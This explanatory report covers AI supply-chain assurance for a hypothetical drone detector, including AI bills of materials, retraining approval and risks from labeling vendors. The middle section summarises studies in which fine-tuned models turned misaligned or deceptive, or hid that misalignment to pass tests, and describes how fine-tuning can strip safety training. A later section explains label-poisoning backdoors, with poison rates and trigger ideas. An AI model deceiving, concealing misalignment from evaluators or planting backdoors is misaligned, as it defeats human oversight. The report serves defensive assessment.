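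Software bills of materials (SBOMs) are most useful in an emergency, such as when someone finds a flaw in a widely used library. An organization can search its SBOMs for that library and quickly find out which of its systems contain it. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets, so the organization can search for a poisoned dataset in the same way.

### What goes on the list

The current US baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued on July 29, 2026, with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from 13 other countries. It has 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, including who wrote it, when and with which tool. The other eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, license, hash, hash algorithm and dependencies. CISA expects a new SBOM with every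 release. Authors who leave a field blank should state whether they don't know the answer or are withholding it.

CISA applies these fields to AI because AI is software, but it added no fields for models or data. It also lets SBOM authors leave out "non-code files", which could easily include weights and datasets. The drone agency's SBOM could therefore meet the baseline and list every Python library on the server but omit the detector's weights.

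In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, in which CISA takes part, published a list of minimum elements for AI to supplement the general ones. The list has 50 elements in seven clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | What it could hold for the drone detector |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the list, when and with which tool; the author's signature |
| System level properties | 9 | The system's name, version and components; how footage moves through it |
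| Models | 13 | Name, producer, hash, license and training method of each model |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Name, hash, origin, sensitivity and license of the footage |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware needed to run the detector |
| Security properties | 4 | Safeguards, certifications, links to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Robustness scores; uptime and speed |

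The parent model (the one the trainers started from) and the labeling vendor both matter a lot for poisoning, but neither has its own field. The parent model belongs under "model description", along with capabilities and limitations. Labeling steps are among the examples under "dataset provenance", but no element is specifically for the name of the company that did the labeling. Searching many lists for one contractor would therefore find every use of it only if whoever wrote each list had included the name and spelled it the same way.

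The G7 agencies state that their elements are not mandatory. Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue in *Driving AI Transparency* that an optional list can't set a minimum, and that some elements, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. Friedman led work on SBOMs in the federal government, so this criticism comes from a supporter. The paper's own starting list has 21 fields, including one for model lineage, but it has no field for the labeling vendor either.

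### An entry for the drone detector

Most SBOMs use one of two formats, CycloneDX or SPDX, and both now have fields for AI. CycloneDX lists a model as a component and can attach a model card, which describes the model's training data, intended use and limits. SPDX has an AI profile for models and a separate profile for datasets, and can link a model to a dataset with a relationship such as "trained on".

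Suppose the agency's engineers start each quarter's training from the previous quarter's weights. The parent of the current detector is then last quarter's detector, and its base model is the pretrained one they first downloaded. (Hugging Face uses "base model" for the immediate parent, which can cause confusion.) A simplified entry, with invented names and shortened hashes, might look like this:

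| Field | Sample entry | Control it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Model | coast-detector 2026-Q4 | CM-8 |
| Model hash | SHA-256 7d1e… | CM-8, SA-10 |
| Parent model | coast-detector 2026-Q3, SHA-256 c40a… | SR-4, SA-10 |
| Base model | open-detector 3.1 from Example Vision Lab, SHA-256 91f7… | CM-8, SR-4 |
| Base model's training data | Withheld by publisher | SR-4 |
| Dataset | coast-frames 2026-Q4, manifest SHA-256 e2b9… | CM-8, SR-4, SA-10 |
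| Labeling vendor | Example Labeling Inc., delivery of October 12, 2026 | SR-4 |
| License | Base model: Apache 2.0; dataset: agency use only | CM-8 |

CM-8, which requires an accurate inventory of the system's components, is the control closest to a bill of materials. An assessor can hash the model weights on the server and look for that hash in the bill of materials. If it isn't there, either the bill is out of date or someone has installed a model without recording it.

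For SR-4, the entry lists the sources but doesn't prove that the files came from them, so the assessor still needs the signatures and build records that support each row. The row for the base model's training data is useful even though it lists no dataset, because it shows the authorizing official that nobody at the agency knows what data the publisher used.

SA-10 requires a system's developer to control and document changes during development. A single entry in the bill of materials covers only one point in time, so the assessor should compare it with last quarter's entry. If the dataset and the labeling vendor both changed, each change should have an approval. The bill of materials doesn't contain those approvals, so an agency that offers it as its only evidence for SA-10 hasn't met the control.

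### How much do publishers fill in?

The agency can fill in most of these rows from its own records, but for the rows about the base model it depends on what the publisher wrote, which is often very little.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) applied an automatic generator to 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The generator, from the software security nonprofit OWASP, reads a model's public page, writes a CycloneDX file and scores the file's completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7.

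Even a score of 54.3 is generous, because 20 of the 100 points available before penalties are for fields that any valid file has, such as the format's name and the file's serial number. Almost every file had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions, or 0.22%, had meaningful content. The files named a license for 73% of models and a training dataset for 39%.

The study found a named dataset for about 84% of image classifiers, compared with 38% of text generators and 20% of text-to-image models. Object detectors may be closer to the classifiers, but the study's breakdown doesn't cover them. When a dataset consists of web links, its name alone is weak evidence of what it contained, because the images behind the links can change.

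The generator probably caused some of the gaps. Seven model-card fields, including intended use and information about training, were empty in all 97,940 files, although at least some publishers of popular models have very likely described their models' intended use. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction method may affect which fields appear.

Studies that don't rely on this generator also found large gaps. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of Hugging Face models had a model card, with a median length of 238 words. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports that nearly 68% of 500 manually reviewed cards gave no information about training data. An analysis of 63,000 models, cited in *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025), found that 30.2% specified their base model and only 8% gave license information.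 The generator study's license figure was 73%, but it covered only models with more than 100 downloads, so neither figure should be used for Hugging Face as a whole.

Some models have no parent, so a missing parent isn't always an omission. When a model does have one, the parent's name may appear in the model card's text even if the proper field is empty. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) used a program to pick out model names from the text of model cards in a benchmark that leaves out the structured fields. The correct parent was among those names in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases. Better generators could recover some of the missing information from the text, but they would also copy any mistakes in it.

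### Checking the parent against the weights

A complete entry in a bill of materials can still be false. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that Hugging Face doesn't verify the parent model a publisher names. They cite Llama3-V, a 2024 project that turned out to be substantially copied from another model.

The parent is one of the few fields that an outsider can sometimes check. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little, so a model stays numerically close to its parent. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads the weights at the same positions in both models and treats each sample as a long vector. It then computes several measures of similarity, among them the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

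$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

A value near 1 means the vectors point in almost the same direction, and unrelated models score close to 0. A quantized copy of one language model scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. A hash can't link a quantized file to its original, so this comparison is a useful addition for converted weights.

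In a test on 15 public models, the tool correctly identified the parent of all 13 models that had one among the eight candidates. It also made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated or merely similar models. For a model made by merging several others, it can estimate the proportion of each.

These are good results from a small test on language models, and nobody seems to have published an equivalent for object detectors. The tool can recognize a parent only if it is among the 37 models in its reference collection. It can't detect distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's outputs without copying its weights. Other researchers have shown that people can alter weights to defeat such fingerprints.

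Nothing similar exists for the dataset and labeling-vendor rows. The agency can hash a dataset and confirm that it matches the list, but this doesn't show that the model was trained on it. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) proposes tying models to their data cryptographically, so that a supplier can commit to a particular dataset without handing it over. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a tool that writes and signs the list during training. For the agency's own quarterly training, this is better than having an engineer fill in a form afterwards, because the system records the files it used and doesn't rely on the engineer's memory.

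### Does anyone have to supply one?

According to a 2025 CISA notice reported by TechInformed, no law, regulation or governmentwide policy required federal agencies to obtain software bills of materials (SBOMs) from software vendors. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) explains that in January 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget rescinded earlier memoranda that had required vendors to attest to their security practices, and left agencies to set requirements based on risk. Agencies may still require vendors by contract to supply a current SBOM on request, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026).

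Medical devices are an exception, since makers must give the Food and Drug Administration an SBOM before selling any device that falls under the law's cybersecurity rules. The Commerce Department planned a similar filing requirement for connected vehicles but dropped it after commenters objected that the information was sensitive.

The US Army adopted a broader rule, its *Software Bill of Materials Policy* (2024), in August 2024. According to Federal News Network's *Army set to require SBOMs for new software by early next year*, the policy was due to add SBOM requirements to most new software contracts by February 2025, with an exemption for cloud services. MeriTalk reports that the Army later rescinded a modern software practices directive that the SBOM policy had cited as background. It is unclear whether the SBOM policy is still in force.

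The Army also wanted an AI bill of materials for Project Linchpin, its program for developing and vetting AI. Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024) lists the three parts planned for it: an ordinary SBOM, a description of the model and its training, and a record of where the data came from. Companies objected that this would expose their intellectual property. In 2024 the Army dropped the idea for a shorter "summary card", Breaking Defense reported.

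No later rule seems to have replaced it. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 gave the department 180 days to write an AI security policy covering threats that include supply-chain attacks. In April, Courtney (2026) still recommended a standard for AI bills of materials, which neither the act nor the Secretary of War's January memorandum on AI provided. The recommendation appears in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Navy officer's study of how the services buy AI. The department's testing manual uses "Data Cards" and "Model Cards", which hold some of the same information. But Courtney found no binding standard for how to structure the data cards, so an assessor can't count on getting the same fields from two programs.

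### Recall without proof

Supporters' best argument for a bill of materials is that it helps an agency find every model affected by bad training data. Suppose the labeling contractor discovers in December that one of its workers left the boxes off painted trucks in April. The agency searches its records for the April delivery and finds it in the entry for the second-quarter detector, which it replaced months ago. If the engineers stopped there, they would miss that the detector now in use descends from the second-quarter one and may have inherited the backdoor. They also have to follow the parent fields forward to find later models derived from the second-quarter detector.

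They can't patch the detector as they would a software library. They would have to go back to the first-quarter weights, correct or remove the bad labels, and repeat the later training. The bill of materials shows them where to restart, but they can do so only if they kept the old files.

Critics reply that most of this information consists of supplier claims that nobody can check against the weights. They are largely right about the datasets and labels, the fields that matter most for poisoning. CISA's minimum elements for SBOMs don't cover accuracy or completeness, and Friedman and Leiserson concede that a bill of materials can't capture how a system behaves.

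For recall, though, the agency needs honest records more than proof. A supplier usually writes the list before anyone knows which component is bad, so it has little reason to hide that one. It has more reason to lie about data it had no right to use, or about a model's foreign ancestry. If the list is part of a contract, a false entry may be a breach, which would give the agency a remedy even if it can't detect the lie in advance.

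Missing entries are a bigger problem than false ones. CISA wants readers of an SBOM to be able to conclude that an unlisted component is absent. They can't conclude this about training data if a model's publisher left it off the list, and Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the largest commercial developers treat this data as a trade secret. If researchers find poison in a popular image collection, the drone agency can't tell from an entry marked "withheld by publisher" whether its base model was trained on that collection.

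Friedman and Leiserson suggest an interim step: contractors would keep the inventory private but must be able to assess newly reported risks and answer customers' questions about particular components. A company could then confirm that it never used a certain dataset without revealing everything it did use. This might work for the labeling contractor or a commercial model vendor. But the drone agency downloaded its base model for free and has no contract with the publisher, so the publisher isn't obliged to answer.

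## When does retraining or fine-tuning an authorized model require a new authorization?

The drone agency's authorizing official approved a system with a particular detector, which the engineers replace every quarter. Each replacement needs a new authorization if the official considers it a significant change. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, the manual for the authorization process, defines a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". Its examples include a new operating system or application, new hardware, different cryptographic modules and a change in how the system processes information, but not retraining a model.

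NIST leaves each organization to set its own criteria for which changes are significant. Under the same guidance, one agency could treat quarterly retraining as maintenance and another could treat it as a new application. It's best to settle the criteria in the security plan before the first retraining, when there is no pressure to deploy.

### From the baseline to the signature

Under the configuration controls, the agency starts from its recorded baseline (CM-2), analyzes a proposed change (CM-4), approves or rejects it (CM-3) and lets only authorized people make it (CM-5). It then verifies under CM-4(2) that the affected controls still work.

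According to FedRAMP's *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring (CA)*, CA-7 requires continuous monitoring of the system, and CA-7(4) requires that monitoring to cover changes. CA-6 requires an official to authorize the system before it starts operating, and the organization to update that authorization at a frequency it sets.

The authorizing official makes the final decision on whether a change needs reauthorization. NIST's quick-start guide (2021) advises against it when continuous monitoring already gives the official enough information to manage the risk. The guide describes reauthorization as an assessment of all the system's controls, but the Risk Management Framework itself allows anything from updating documents on a specific problem to repeating the whole initial process.

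The framework also lists events that can prompt a new decision, including supply-chain changes that affect the risk to a running system. A new labeling contractor or base model fits that description better than ordinary retraining does.

### What belongs in the baseline of a learned system

An ordinary server's baseline lists its software versions and settings. For the detector, the engineers would also need to record how they produced the weights and how well the weights performed.

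| Item | What the engineers record | Why they need it |
|---|---|---|
| Data version | Hashes of the frames and labels, and which frames they kept for testing | To find and remove a bad batch |
| Code | Exact versions of the training program and its libraries | To tell the effect of a library update from the effect of new data |
| Random seed | The number that starts the random number generator, which sets the order of the images | To see how much the result depends on chance |
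| Hyperparameters | Settings chosen before training, such as the number of passes through the data | To repeat the training under the same conditions |
| Weights | Hashes of the starting weights and the finished ones | To identify the approved detector |
| Evaluation results | Scores for each kind of object, and every detection on the test frames | To compare the next detector with this one |

They should also record the confidence level above which the detector draws a box. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 could remove faint boats from the output without changing the model's weights.

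NIST's draft text for CM-2 covers code and data settings but doesn't mention seeds or evaluation results. An unexplained new seed is worth asking about, because an attacker can influence a model through the random numbers used in training.

### Why ordinary impact analysis fails

When a programmer changes 20 lines of ordinary code, an analyst can read them, find the parts of the program that depend on them and test those parts. Retraining can change every weight in a model, and nobody can tell what effect this will have by reading the new weights. Reading the new training data may not reveal the effect either, because a narrow set of examples can change a model's behavior on subjects the examples never mention.

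In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each answered with code that had a security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, up from 0% before fine-tuning. These included statements that AI should enslave humans and suggestions to hire a hitman. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

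Models fine-tuned on secure code did not behave this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for flawed code for a reason such as education. An analyst who compared only the answers in the two insecure-code datasets would have found no difference.

A refusal test could have missed the problem, because the insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests. A test that used only one answer format could also have missed it. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers formatted as Python strings, misaligned answers became more common in all the insecure-code models, including some that had previously seemed unaffected.

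Fine-tuning can also erode safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on harmless examples from standard datasets had this effect. One proposed explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and a small part of the weights, so further training can easily disturb it. An attacker can exploit this. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers selected harmless examples that the model represented similarly to harmful ones, then fine-tuned it on them to weaken its safety training. Another group encoded harmful requests and answers so that each training example looked harmless.

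Researchers have since questioned how to measure emergent misalignment and how robust it is. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and compared each model before and after on eight kinds of bad behavior. If $r$ is how often a behavior occurs, they express the change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

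$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

A model that deceived in 50% of test cases before fine-tuning and 70% afterwards would have a Δ of 0.4. Averaged over behaviors and datasets, Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models changed least, but one of them, Gemma-4-31B, still had a Δ of 0.425 for deception. The Qwen result may be due to the fine-tuning method, which left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched.

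Ordinary test scores revealed little of this. Six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of their original capability, including Llama-3.3-70B, whose average Δ was 0.306. Even the eight questions that many earlier studies used to detect emergent misalignment missed some of it. Models trained on the insecure-code dataset averaged zero on those questions, but their Δ for discrimination was 0.18. Domingues and colleagues used only one seed for each combination, so another run could give somewhat different figures. They also cite 2026 research in which attempts to remove the misalignment only hid it, leaving models that passed standard tests but misbehaved in a certain context.

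*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the misalignment effect is more brittle than earlier work suggested. A few well-behaved examples seemed to erase it almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the answers in the data, which is a good reason to distrust any single misalignment rate. The finding offers an analyst little reassurance, because few people would think to check answer length in a security review.

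Tests before fine-tuning may eventually give early warning that a model will behave badly afterwards. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found they could use a model's internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning to predict how well-behaved its answers would be after it.

All these studies tested language models. The drone detector has no safety training to erode and can't give harmful advice, but new data can still affect how it performs on frames that look nothing like that data. For example, winter footage might make it worse at finding boats in summer haze. The engineers can't predict such effects from a description of the change, so for the analysis that CM-4 requires, they have to train a candidate detector away from the operational server and test it before deciding whether to install it.

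### A quarterly retraining, step by step

Each quarter, the engineers add new frames and labels but keep everything else the same, including the training code, library versions, hyperparameters and list of objects. If a library needs a security patch, they first retrain on the old data with the patched library, so that they can tell the patch's effect from that of the new footage.

They also have to choose the starting weights. Continuing from last quarter's detector could carry over a backdoor, so it's safer to start from the same base model each time and train on all the approved footage so far. This takes more computing, but the detector is small.

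They test the candidate on a permanent set of frames that never enter training, say the same 4,000 vehicles as before, and on some of this quarter's frames. Someone other than the contractor should label both sets. A detector that finds 94% of 4,000 vehicles has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.94 \times 0.06}{4000}} \approx 0.004$$

A rule that rejects any drop of more than one point is therefore reasonable, but a much tighter one would often reject good detectors. For a type of boat that appears only 100 times, the standard error is 2.4 points, so the engineers would need more examples to set a useful limit.

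The agency should compare each candidate with the detector the official originally authorized, as well as with the previous quarter's detector. If the only rule is that each detector may score at most one point lower than the last, the score could fall from 94% to 86% in two years without breaking the rule.

The engineers then compare the old and new detectors vehicle by vehicle. Each might find 3,760 of the 4,000, even though the new one misses 150 trucks that the old one found and finds 150 others that the old one missed. Someone can look through the 150 newly missed trucks for anything they have in common.

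A change board approves the candidate under CM-3. CM-3(4) requires the board to include a security representative, and the engineer who trained the detector shouldn't have the deciding vote. If the agency has adopted CM-5(4), which isn't in any FedRAMP baseline, two people must then authorize the installation. The authorizing official receives the results as part of continuous monitoring.

CM-2(3) requires the agency to keep earlier configurations so that it can roll back, and lets it choose how many. Keeping one isn't enough if the contractor reports bad labels months after sending them. A detector's 40 million weights take up 160 megabytes at four bytes each, so the agency has room to keep every detector, along with its data, code and settings. To roll back, the engineers point the server at the last detector trained before the bad labels arrived and check that it runs properly. They should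 practice rolling back, because the old detector may not recognize newer kinds of boat, and the analysts who use it need to know that.

### Models that learn from operations

Suppose the agency's analysts flag false detections, and those corrections go into the next training set. Someone who wants to hide trucks could leave plywood trucks with a distinctive roof pattern along the beach. The analysts would correctly flag them as false detections, and the detector might learn to ignore a real truck with that roof. As with the painted shed roofs, the attacker needs no account on any agency system, so restricting access under CM-5 won't prevent the attack.

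If the detector updates itself after every correction, nobody can analyze or approve a change before it takes effect, as CM-4 and CM-3 require. The agency can instead collect the corrections and put them through the quarterly process with the rest of the data, including any filtering. Some systems, such as spam filters, need updates sooner. For those, the agency could approve automatic limits, so that the system stops learning and returns to its last approved weights if it fails a test on fixed inputs. NIST's outline mentions the problem only briefly, as "uncontrolled iterations updating the training model", under a control on denial of service.

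Learning from operations can also change how the agency must protect the model. Kressel and colleagues write that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, the organization must assume that the information is now part of the model. If the drones film a restricted site and the detector trains on that footage, the agency should protect the weights as it protects the footage. It could no longer copy the weights freely to a less secure test server. NIST's examples of significant changes include a change in the types of information a system handles, so training on the footage could also require a new decision by the official.

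### Models that a vendor updates

An agency that uses a language model through a vendor's cloud service can't freeze or even hash the weights. Since February 2026, FedRAMP has let cloud providers notify agencies of significant changes instead of asking permission first (FedRAMP, *Delivering Significant Change*, 2026). FedRAMP's reasoning, given in *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard*, is that an authorization already includes authority to make most changes that benefit customers.

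Providers have had the option of following the current rules, in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), since July 4, 2026. Existing providers on the traditional authorization path (Rev5) must follow them from January 1, 2027, with a grace period until June 1. The notice an agency gets depends on the type of change.

| Type of change | Example | Notice to agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches and regular code improvements | None |
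| Adaptive | Adding models to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Within 10 business days after the change |
| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that trains on federal customer data | 30 and 10 business days before the change, then within 5 business days after finishing it and after verifying it |

A change that moves the whole service to a different certification class needs a new assessment. In an emergency, a provider can make even a transformative change before sending the notices.

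None of FedRAMP's examples covers a provider that retrains an existing model without changing its name. Most changes that don't happen regularly count as adaptive, so a yearly update would probably require a notice. A provider that updates its model every week could argue that the updates are routine. FedRAMP tells providers not to send formal notices for routine changes, so agencies might be told least about frequently updated models.

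In *Significant Change Notifications* (2025), FedRAMP expects the agency's authorizing official to account for the risk of such changes. A contract can help the agency manage that risk. NIST suggests requiring outside providers to report changes they have made or planned, and says the customer may need a representative in the provider's change process if the system is important enough. The agency can also ask for a fixed model version for a set period and for notice of every new version, regardless of how FedRAMP classifies the change.

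The agency should still run its own tests, perhaps daily, with the same questions each time. Because a language model's answers vary, the agency needs several answers to each question to tell a real change from chance. If the results move outside their usual range, it can stop using the service for important work until the vendor explains why.

### Reauthorize every time, approve changes in advance or authorize the pipeline?

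The most cautious approach is to reauthorize the system after every retraining. The official then knows which detector is running. But if each reauthorization requires a full assessment, the assessor would recheck passwords and firewalls four times a year, even though only the detector had changed. The engineers might also put off retraining to avoid the paperwork, leaving an outdated detector in service. NIST allows a review of only the affected controls, which makes this approach more practical for a model that changes once or twice a year.

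The agency could instead ask the official to approve a range of changes in advance. The Food and Drug Administration already does this for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes its intended changes, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the agency has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The drone agency's plan might look like this:

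| Proposed change | Who decides |
|---|---|
| New frames labeled by the same contractor, with all tests within limits | Change board |
| Security patch to a training library, with all tests within limits | Change board, after a separate training run |
| Score more than two points below the originally authorized detector | Authorizing official |
| New base model or labeling contractor | Authorizing official |
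| Infrared cameras, or a new task such as finding people | Authorizing official |
| Corrections from analysts added to the training data | Authorizing official |

The plan is only as good as its tests, and a detector with a backdoor can pass all of them.

Under the third approach, the official authorizes the training pipeline and reviews its risk continuously. NIST calls this ongoing authorization and requires a program that monitors all the implemented controls. The Defense Department has encouraged a version of it since 2022, when it issued a memorandum calling for continuous monitoring, active cyber defense and a secure process for building software. Continuous authorization is also a goal of the Department of War's 2025 risk-management construct. Neither gives a threshold for when a retrained model counts as a significant change, so military officials still have to judge that themselves.

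Continuous authorization makes sense for a team that retrains every week, because no official can review each of 52 detectors a year. It also gives an attacker the most to gain from a single foothold, since a poisoned batch that passes the automatic tests goes straight into use. The drone agency retrains only four times a year and has time for people to review each candidate, so approving a range of changes in advance suits it better. The official can also set the authorization to expire after a fixed period, such as one year, and review all four retrainings together at that point.

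## How far do supply-chain controls reach the people who label the data?

The drone agency's plan for routine changes lets the change board approve new frames labeled by "the same contractor". But the contractor could replace half its workers, or pass the job to another company, without changing its name. Each worker decides what the detector learns from the frames they handle, so the agency has a reason to care who does the labeling.

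### What labelers do

Labelers draw boxes around the objects in each frame and name each object, following written instructions for awkward cases, such as a truck half hidden by a tree. A more experienced worker may review the frame, and an auditor may later check a sample.

The agency may never deal with the people who label its data. It hires a prime contractor, which may hire a labeling company, which may offer the work to freelancers on an online platform. Platform workers often have to sign a non-disclosure agreement when they accept a task, according to Tech Policy Press, and may not learn who the client is. GIJN's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South* describes workers in East Africa and South Asia who drew rectangles around people in security-camera footage. They didn't know they were helping to build facial recognition for suppressing dissent in Russia.

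Some freelancers also supply the images. Tech Policy Press found a job on the Telus platform that paid people in Egypt $50 to record videos imitating security-camera footage. Someone doing that job controls what the video shows and may also control how it is described.

A labeler can poison the drone detector from their own account by leaving the bounding box off a painted truck, and the access log will show only normal activity. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, likewise argues that access controls and encryption are the wrong tools against poisoned training data, which calls for ways to filter the data itself.

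The agency can hash each frame of the original footage before sending it out, so it would notice if the labeler altered a picture. The labeler therefore has to use trucks that are already in the footage, unless an accomplice parks painted ones on the beach.

### Who labels for the military

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in surveillance imagery automatically. Google, then a contractor on the project, sent satellite images and labeling instructions to CrowdFlower that October, according to internal emails reported by The Intercept (2019). CrowdFlower distributed small tasks to online workers, so at least some of Maven's early labels came from them.

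The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, took over Maven in 2022, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract*. Scale AI, a large labeling company, held the labeling work. In September 2025, NGA chose a smaller company, Enabled Intelligence, for the follow-on contract, called Sequoia. The contract has a three-year base period and a four-year option, with a ceiling of $708.3 million, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). Agencies can order up to that amount but aren't committed to spending it all.

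Scale challenged the award, but the U.S. Court of Federal Claims upheld NGA's decision in *Scale AI, Inc. v. United States* (2026), issued under seal in July and published in August. Scale still has plenty of military work, including a $500 million contract the Pentagon gave it in May 2026 to help sift data and support decisions, as reported in Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026).

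The public record contains more about the companies than about their workers. Sequoia's bidders had to pass a security evaluation, which included a certificate about the company's foreign interests. Scale failed the evaluation at first and passed after revising its proposal. The certificate helps NGA judge whether a foreign owner could influence a bidder, but it does not cover the workers who label the data.

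Enabled Intelligence specializes in labeling for classified systems. It has 150 employees in Virginia and recently added secure facilities there, according to Newsroom America's *Enabled Intelligence Expands Falls Church HQ to 30,000 Square Feet* (2026). Anyone who labels classified images needs a security clearance, and with rare exceptions only US citizens can get one. But neither NGA nor the company seems to have published how many of Sequoia's labelers have clearances, whether all of them work in the United States, or what rules apply to unclassified images.

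The company also has partners on the contract, including BAE Systems, Vantor and Whiteboard Federal. Seekr joined as a subcontractor in August 2026 to build AI agents that speed up labeling and quality checks (Edwards, 2026, *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA*). A fault in one of those agents could affect far more labels than one dishonest worker, and no background check would find it.

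Other military work has gone to companies with very different workforces. In February 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that Appen, an Australian company, had worked for Big Safari, a secretive US unit that equips spy planes (the Pulitzer Center carries the report). Appen uses nearly a million data workers around the world. In *Done Data Work?*, a commentary on the report, Kauffman (2026) says that many of those who unknowingly worked for the US military were in Kenya. Kauffman objects to the pay and secrecy, and nobody has accused these workers of sabotage. Still, an agency would struggle to identify who had handled its data.

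### Leaks and bad labels

Most publicly known security incidents at labeling vendors are leaks. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In spring 2026, it confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The attackers got in through LiteLLM, a compromised open-source package. Meta paused its work with Mercor, and a lawsuit alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud (The Next Web, 2026).

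In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI had left thousands of pages of client project documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Outsiders could also edit some of them. Edit access to labeling instructions would be worse than read access, because changing one sentence could make every honest worker on a project label something wrongly.

The same month, Inc. magazine reported that unqualified contributors had flooded an earlier Scale project for Google with junk work. They put bad data into the pipeline, apparently because they wanted to get paid for as little effort as possible. No public report seems to describe a labeler who deliberately planted errors in 2025 or 2026. That is mildly reassuring, though a vendor that found such errors would probably have blamed carelessness.

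A leak can still lead to poisoning. Someone with a list of workers and projects knows whom to bribe or impersonate, and a stolen password may let them submit labels. After a breach at its contractor, the drone agency should ask whether the intruder could change data as well as read it. Hashes taken on delivery won't detect changes made to labels earlier, on the contractor's platform.

### How many wrong labels does it take?

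Random labeling errors do little harm. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained a model to recognize digits using 100 randomly labeled examples for every clean one, and it still got more than 90% of test digits right. The random errors were spread across all the digits, so they largely canceled out.

Far fewer labeling errors are enough when they are deliberate, because they all push the model toward the same mistake. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) planted only about 50 images to give a face recognition system a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. They added a trigger to those images as well as mislabeling them, and a labeler at the drone contractor couldn't add the trigger unnoticed.

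In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) planted a backdoor in an image classifier by changing only the training labels. They chose label errors that would push the model in roughly the same direction as training images containing a trigger. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten categories, changing 2% of the labels produced a backdoor that worked 99.4% of the time and lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures by 1.8 percentage points.

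That is 1,000 labels, which the attacker has to pick from across the whole dataset after a good deal of computation. A worker with a queue of a few hundred frames couldn't do this, but someone who manages the delivery at the labeling company could.

A simpler method uses ordinary objects as the trigger, so nobody has to paint anything. In *Clean-image Backdoor* (2023), Chen, Lou and colleagues attacked models that list everything in a picture. They changed the labels only on pictures that contained a certain combination of objects, and the attack worked up to 98% of the time. At the drone agency, a labeler might leave out the label for every truck parked next to a red boat.

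These experiments used classifiers, mostly on small or tightly cropped pictures, so they don't give a number for an aerial detector. They suggest that the agency should worry about dozens to perhaps a thousand bad labels, depending on how well the attacker can choose them. One person can easily produce dozens in a day.

### What the controls can require of a vendor

| Control | What the agency can require | Where it falls short for labelers |
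|---|---|---|
| SR-3 | A process for finding and fixing supply-chain weaknesses; with SR-3(3), the same terms for subcontractors as for the prime | No baseline includes SR-3(3) |
| SR-5 | Buying methods that reduce risk, such as contract limits on subcontracting | Shapes the contract, not the daily work |
| SR-6 | Regular reviews of the vendor, including how it chooses and checks subcontractors | Reviewers see procedures and samples, not every label |
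| SR-8 | Prompt notice of a compromise | The vendor can report only what it notices |
| SA-9 | Compliance with the agency's security rules, and monitoring of it; with SA-9(5), limits on where the work takes place | NIST's baselines leave SA-9(5) out |
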